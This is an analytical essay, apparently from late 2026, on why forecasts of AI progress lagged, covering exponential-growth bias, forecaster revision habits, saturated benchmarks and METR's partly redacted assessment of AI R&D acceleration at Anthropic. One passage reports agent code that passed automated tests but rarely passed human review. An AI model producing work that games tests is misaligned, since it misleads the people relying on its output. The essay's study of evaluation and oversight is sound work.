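In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to use intuition to continue rapidly rising series, such as a pollution index. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported that people continued the series as if it were growing exponentially, but used only a fraction, typically less than 0.2, of the true exponent.

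Something that doubles every month grows 1,024-fold in ten months. Someone who uses only a fifth of the exponent expects it to grow by a factor of 2^0.2 each month, or about 15%, and so only fourfold over the same ten months.

Longer series didn't help, as the title of the 1978 paper indicates, but showing the numbers falling rather than rising did. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by the same two researchers, reports that about a quarter of participants answered the numerical problems correctly when the numbers fell. For AI, this suggests plotting the falling cost of a task rather than the number of tasks a dollar buys.

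*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, by Lammers and colleagues (2020), asked people to recall the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. Their average answers rose almost in a straight line and were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

The wording of a question greatly affects how far people underestimate exponential growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele had people estimate how far a disease would spread in a month, starting from just under 1,000 cases. The correct answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 when the question gave a daily growth rate of 26%, but 256,000 when it gave a doubling time of three days, which is almost the same rate. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*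 found that people underestimated growth most when it was graphed on an ordinary scale. Their predictions were much closer on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the page multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

AI specialists are used to doubling times and logarithmic charts, so they should be less prone to this bias. The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon supports this. People who used a fifth of the exponent would have predicted about 2 hours for the end of 2026, but the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, which matched METR's original trend. The experts seem to have understood exponential growth but assumed an outdated growth rate.

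Expecting growth to slow down isn't always a mistake. Most exponential growth eventually levels off, so forecasters may have learned from experience to predict less than the curve implies. When they do this for AI, they are in effect assuming that a ceiling or some other obstacle is already close.

### Todd's two mistakes

Todd gives a rare first-hand account of how such errors entered AI forecasts. His habit of forecasting midway between the old trend and the new one was reasonable in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster progress would last. Over 20 months, a quantity grows about 7-fold if it doubles every seven months and 32-fold if it doubles every four. A forecaster who finds both rates equally likely might predict about 15-fold growth.

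A forecast halfway between the two trends soon becomes wrong as evidence favours one of them. If three independent results each favour the faster trend by 3 to 1, its probability should rise from 50% to 96%, and the forecast should move most of the way to 32-fold. A forecaster as conservative as Edwards's students, with k at a third, would reach only 75% and stay much nearer the middle. Todd says he also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

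His other mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small. Someone who expects the score to rise by two points at each step will predict 10% four steps after a score of 2%. If the score doubles at each step, it will be 32% by then.

Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so the odds of solving a problem are a better measure of progress there. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, and to 94% by September 2026. These were gains of 38 and then 54 percentage points, while the odds rose about 33-fold in the first year and 24-fold in the next nine months, or five doublings and then four and a half. Progress was fairly steady in odds, although it looked like a sudden leap in percentage points. Todd had forecast a score of 97% for 2030.

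Todd's account is the closest thing to direct evidence that these errors affected AI forecasts. But it is one person's explanation after the fact, and it can't show how many other forecasters went wrong for the same reasons.

### Excuses after a failed forecast

Conservatism and poor extrapolation could affect even someone with no stake in the answer, but people also defend what they have already said. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and went back to the experts once the outcomes were known. They changed their minds less than they should have, given their own earlier answers. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) lists the excuses of those who had been wrong. Some said they had been almost right, because the event nearly happened. Others said that only the timing was off, that an unforeseeable shock had intervened, or that theirs had been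 the right mistake to make.

Both sides of the argument about AI can make excuses for failed forecasts. Someone who expected AI to replace radiologists by 2021 can say that only the timing was wrong, but a timeline is a forecast about timing, so they are admitting the error. Someone who thought AI would never produce original mathematics can say that the problems it solved turned out not to need originality.

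The excuse that a task didn't require general intelligence after all is sometimes correct. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, people learned something about progress in AI, but also that a machine could win at chess without much general ability. Forecasters can guard against using this excuse too freely by saying in advance which achievements they would count as evidence of general ability. Nobody seems to have measured how often AI forecasters make such excuses, or whether those who make them revise less.

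### Do small steps suit a fast trend?

Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their answers to 481 questions. They measured each person's habits on half the questions and their accuracy on the rest. The table gives average Brier scores. Lower is better, and on the scale used here, always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

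| Size of revisions | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.432 | 0.374 |
| Small | 0.394 | 0.292 |

The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters made about five forecasts and changed their estimates by 11 points. People who often re-entered their old forecast unchanged were slightly less accurate.

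Small revisions were more a sign of accuracy than a cause of it. People who made them had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started no better than others but improved over time. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated everyone's final forecasts with larger or smaller revisions. Larger revisions would have helped 65% of forecasters and smaller ones 25%, so telling people to revise by less would have made their forecasts worse. But enlarging everyone's revisions would have improved the average score by only 0.3%.

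Half of the questions lasted less than three months, and most of the news was gradual. The researchers warn that their results may not hold where single events can change a great deal, as in sport or clinical trials. This can also happen in AI, as in May 2026, when a single METR result, for Mythos, nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast.

Small steps cause particular trouble when the target itself keeps moving. Suppose METR's horizon doubles every four months, and each month a forecaster closes a fraction f of the gap between their estimate and the latest measurement. If g is the monthly growth in doublings, the estimate settles at a constant distance behind:

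lag = g × (1 − f) / f

With g = 1/4 and f = 1/5, the lag is one doubling, so the estimate stays at half the true value however long the forecaster keeps revising.

The remedy is to forecast the rate of growth as well as the present level. Someone who expects a doubling every four months needs only small corrections as new models arrive on schedule, even though the horizon is rising fast. A large revision is necessary when the rate changes or when the forecaster discovers they had it wrong. Cotra's jump from 24 hours to more than 100 was a revision of this kind.

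### The fear of looking foolish

Some proposed causes of slow revision are social, and the evidence for them is thinner. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, starts from a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. People look at others to judge whether there is an emergency while trying to look calm themselves.

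Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving the building socially safe. He argues that AGI will have no such alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it. He therefore expected experts to avoid saying AGI was close until very late, for fear of looking foolish.

Yudkowsky describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One was confident that scores on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. Within months a new method reached about 70%, which was still consistent with the prediction. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about AGI had not come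 from any model of progress.

Yudkowsky cites a survey as further evidence. Researchers asked when all occupations would be automated said in 121 years, while those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people said in 44. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to a sense of which answer is socially acceptable. A reader of the essay on LessWrong suggested instead that the first group may have pushed its final date back to stay consistent with the dates it had already given for several particular jobs.

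Another explanation in the essay is that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because the easy parts are finished. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but argues that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty.

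None of this shows that embarrassment has made AI forecasts too slow. The smoke experiment measured whether people acted, not what they believed. Researchers who answer surveys don't have to defend their answers in public, yet their median date for solving a Millennium-type problem was decades too late. A direct test would randomly assign forecasters to answer anonymously or under their own names, then compare their dates.

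Professional identity may also slow revision. A researcher who has built a career on the view that language models are a dead end would lose standing by abandoning it, and so would one who has promised that they lead straight to AGI. This explanation is plausible, but accusing a researcher of this bias is easier than proving it, and a researcher with a stake in the answer can still be right.

### Pressures to revise too much

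Social pressure can also make forecasters revise too quickly. By September 2026 company leaders were announcing AGI, so in some circles sceptics may now risk looking foolish. Groupthink, in which members of a close group keep their doubts to themselves, is a danger wherever forecasters read the same blogs and use the same few charts. If ten of them shorten their timelines after seeing the same graph, an outsider may wrongly count their revisions as ten independent pieces of evidence.

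Warnings against slow revision can also do harm. Atanasov and colleagues note that American intelligence agencies train analysts to avoid underreacting, which could lead them to overreact. Todd found most of his forecasts too slow, but he thinks his forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Hype about new models can cause small errors that add up. The leader on Epoch AI's index changes about seven times a year. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% on some claim about AI, and each new leader is weak evidence for it, enough to justify moving from 50% to 51%. Seven new leaders should raise the forecast to 57%, but someone who overreacts as much as the participants in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment would reach 63%. If a strong result then favours the claim by 9 to 1, the correct forecast rises to 92%. The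 same person would underreact to this result and end at 89%. The two errors nearly cancel, so the final forecast alone would not reveal either of them.

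## Evidence that is hard to read

A forecaster with none of these biases could still revise late or in the wrong direction, because much of the evidence about AI is old, secret or ambiguous. Sometimes the only available test can no longer measure the best models.

### When a test runs out

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that involve repairing real software. Epoch AI found that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of them, and it cites analyses suggesting that 5–10% of the problems are faulty. If 8% are faulty and no correct answer passes them, a perfect programmer would score 92%. An improvement from 88% to 90% would then close half the remaining gap, even though it would look like a plateau on a chart.

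Test scores level off in the same way whether the model or the test has reached its limit. One way to find out which is to have people attempt the unsolved problems. If they succeed where several generations of models have failed, the models may have reached their limit. Another way is to give the models a harder test. If models that tied on the old test score differently on the new one, the old test had reached its limit.

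METR's time horizon has no top score, but it can't reach far beyond the longest tasks in the set. On 8 May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had already enlarged the set in January from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. That is still very few for measuring a strong model. Suppose that all 31 take exactly eight hours, and that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. The horizon is then eight hours multiplied by the odds of success on these tasks:

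| Long tasks solved, out of 31 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 28 | 75 hours |
| 29 | 116 hours |
| 30 | 240 hours |
| 31 | No finite estimate |

A single extra success can double the result. METR's actual calculation uses all the tasks and is less extreme, but it has the same weakness near the top.

The 16-hour warning applies to that older set. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. But it is harder to establish how long a person would need for longer tasks, and METR already relies on experts' estimates for some. ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times are systematically wrong by about as much as individual people differ, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short. A measured horizon of five hours might really be two hours or eleven. The doubling time is more reliable,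 but it would also be off if more skilled people were timed on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check for this bias.

Some measures are incomplete, and others are discontinued. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey looked almost exactly right about RE-Bench in 2025, but the final score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them. Forecasters were also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question was never answered.

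### METR's assessment of Anthropic

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in February 2026, but outsiders could not have known this until the company published its data in November. Even a careful forecast made in August would have missed about six months of the faster fall.

Anthropic gave outsiders access to internal evidence sooner, under conditions. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October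 2025.

The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

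METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total speed-up were 1.9-fold, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7-fold (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

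Readers can't check most of this evidence because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to protect information that could help other developers go faster, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, so even people who saw it were unsure how to interpret it.

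METR also disclosed some problems with the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

### What outsiders could infer

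In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would naturally have taken it to mean well short of two.

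Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to work out from the public version how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but had not seen the redacted material. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate and total progress doubles, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.
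2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods goes up with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of that speed-up. Allowing for some uncertainty about the first step, she gets 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so after several months of faster progress the figure must be higher still, maybe 10 times.

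The answer depends heavily on the starting number. If methods originally supplied half of all progress and AI caused the whole acceleration, a 1.3-fold speed-up, the low end of METR's range, requires methods to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour to rise about 2.6-fold. A threefold speed-up, the high end, requires methods to improve 5 times as fast and labour to rise 25-fold. The required rise in labour therefore varies almost tenfold across METR's range, even before the third step.

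Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report informally. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial with early-2025 tools, METR (2025) found that experienced software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it made them faster. Code output is more objective, though it measures only part of the job. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

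Public models gave a weaker signal. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's internal models rule out that interpretation. He had not expected so many people to be surprised, since company insiders had been warning of short timelines for months. Outsiders had some reason to discount warnings from people with a financial stake. METR had no such stake, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. A finding that contradicts the investigators' expectations deserves more weight, even when they can't publish their reasons.

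### Old starting points

An outdated starting value may explain nearly half of the error in the median revenue forecast in AI Digest's survey. The question gave a starting value of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion because it used OpenAI's figure from August 2024. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the starting value. The same growth from the correct value would have given about $22 billion, and the actual result was $30.4 billion. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 1.9, the product of 1.36 from the old starting value and 1.4 from underestimated growth. This split assumes that respondents multiplied the number they were given, as many of their explanations suggest.

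Respondents might also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, though Epoch AI doubts it. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full-year total.

An outdated baseline can also make a forecast look more accurate than it would have been with current data. Some forecasters started from 55% on SWE-bench Verified, because the survey's organisers didn't add o3's score of 71.7% until several weeks after the survey opened. The median forecast was too high, and it would probably have been even higher if everyone had started from the newer score.

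The faster something grows, the sooner a measurement of it goes out of date. If a time horizon doubles every four months, a measurement from two months ago is about 30% too low. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, often publishes later than that, and skips some models.

### Scores and usefulness

Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how to interpret the scores.

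METR's own description of its tasks partly supports Erdil's side. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to define. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee, rather than for someone who already knows the project. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In a small 2025 experiment, an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

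Naam compared benchmark-based time horizons with data from real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

Whether this gap matters for long depends on whether it is growing. If real work stays 33 times behind and both horizons double every four months, real work trails the benchmarks by

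log₂(33) × 4 ≈ 20 months

and usefulness arrives late but does arrive. If the gap keeps widening, benchmark progress is failing to carry over, and a plateau in useful ability becomes more likely. Naam finds that it widened between June and October. That is a short period, and the benchmark side is partly an extrapolation. Another year of internal data, from more companies, would go a long way towards settling the matter. Fresh trials in which chance decides who may use AI would help too, as would blind comparisons of finished work.

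Revenue, by contrast, suggests that AI is useful outside of tests. Customers paid far more for AI than AI Digest's forecasters had expected, even though those forecasters were more bullish than almost anyone. People seldom keep paying for a tool that only does well on tests, although some of the money may come from companies that are still experimenting.

### Redefining intelligence

The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet". Under that definition, no machine could count as intelligent, and AI would stay below human level whatever it achieved. Someone who drops each test once a machine passes it will likewise see a limit on AI regardless of the evidence.

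Some redefinitions are justified, though. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue, it was reasonable to drop chess as a test, because a program could evidently play well without anything else Hofstadter expected to come with that ability.

A test that works for people can fail for machines. A person who does brilliantly in a law exam can usually also summarise a meeting or notice that a client is confused. The exam doesn't test these abilities, but among people they tend to go together. If a model passes the exam and can't do the rest, critics are right to say that the score means less for a model than for a person. But no evidence could test a critic's claim if it is only that the model isn't "really" thinking. Critics should be able to name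 the missing ability, show that the model lacks it, and accept the result if a later model turns out to have it.

A company that announces AGI after quietly replacing "most economically valuable work" with an easier test has also changed the definition to suit the result.

### How questions shape the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, considered three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid progress" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. According to the institute's summary, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% probability. Critics pointed out that the question had instead asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality.

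These are different quantities. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 35–42–23, with "rapid" last, should answer 23% while giving "rapid" no chance of being the most popular choice. Another expert may give the same answer because they think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it. The institute presumably used a vote because it provides a definite answer where the scenarios are vague, but the result should not have been reported as a plain probability. Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario included considerable progress, so anyone who expected a standstill had no suitable option.

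Small changes of wording have large effects on surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, half the researchers gave the year by which machines would have some stated chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The other half gave the chance for some stated year. Adamczewski lists the median answers:

| Wording | Median answer |
|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance be 50%? | 20 years |
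| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |

The forecast reaches even odds in 20 years with the first wording and in 40 years with the second. The researchers were assigned to the two wordings at random, so differences of opinion between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap.

Analysts then have to combine the answers. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives about 1%, because this method gives more weight to the second expert's extreme doubt. Which method is better depends on whether someone who says 0.1% really means it.

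Adamczewski's preferred analysis combines the questions about tasks with those about occupations and takes the median expert at each date. Using the same answers, this moves the year of even odds from the widely reported 2047 to 2073. He advises against quoting a single year and suggests saying that full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Even that summary hides a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048. On whether machines will be able to do every occupation by 2100, many answers are near zero and many others near certainty, so few experts hold a view close to the average. A forecaster who follows such surveys should compare only answers to the same question, combined in the same way.

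### Remedies

Forecasters can write down in advance what would change their minds. Someone who gives a 40% chance to a ceiling near human level might name a test of judgement that AI has an even chance of passing by the end of 2027, and decide that a pass would lower the 40% to 15%. To be consistent, they must also raise it to 65% if AI fails. If 65% seems far too high, one of the other numbers is wrong, and it is better to correct it before the result comes in.

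Anthropic's safety policy contains a commitment of this sort. The company meets its threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The company had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had done so, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Because the rule was written down, Anthropic had to answer publicly. But the company judged its own progress, and the words "or expects" made the date of crossing a matter of opinion. A better rule would name the measure and someone other than the company to apply it. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI forecasters who write such rules revise more accurately.

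Following several indicators protects against the failure of any one of them, which is why Epoch AI wants more data on AI's effects outside benchmarks. Each indicator still needs careful interpretation. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Combined growth can rise like this even if no company speeds up, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. If two companies start at $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion and keep growing 3.5-fold and 10-fold, their combined revenue grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. Todd therefore thinks the important question is whether Anthropic can keep up its pace now that it makes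 up more of the total.

The evidence for regular revision is better. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters who made frequent revisions became more accurate over time. But they chose how often to revise, so the result doesn't prove that a fixed schedule would help everyone. Revising on a schedule also can't make up for missing evidence. The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in August 2026 and still gave a very low probability to the acceleration that METR reported in November.

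Outside access has been tried, and it revealed things that public documents had obscured. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey behind it was small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". By autumn, METR could also compare the public and private versions of the August report. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything because some information would help malicious users or competitors.

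Under this arrangement, the public gets a better-informed opinion but cannot check it. METR won the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, so readers at least know where information is missing. A second evaluator with the same access, working separately, could show how far the twofold estimate depends on METR's judgement.
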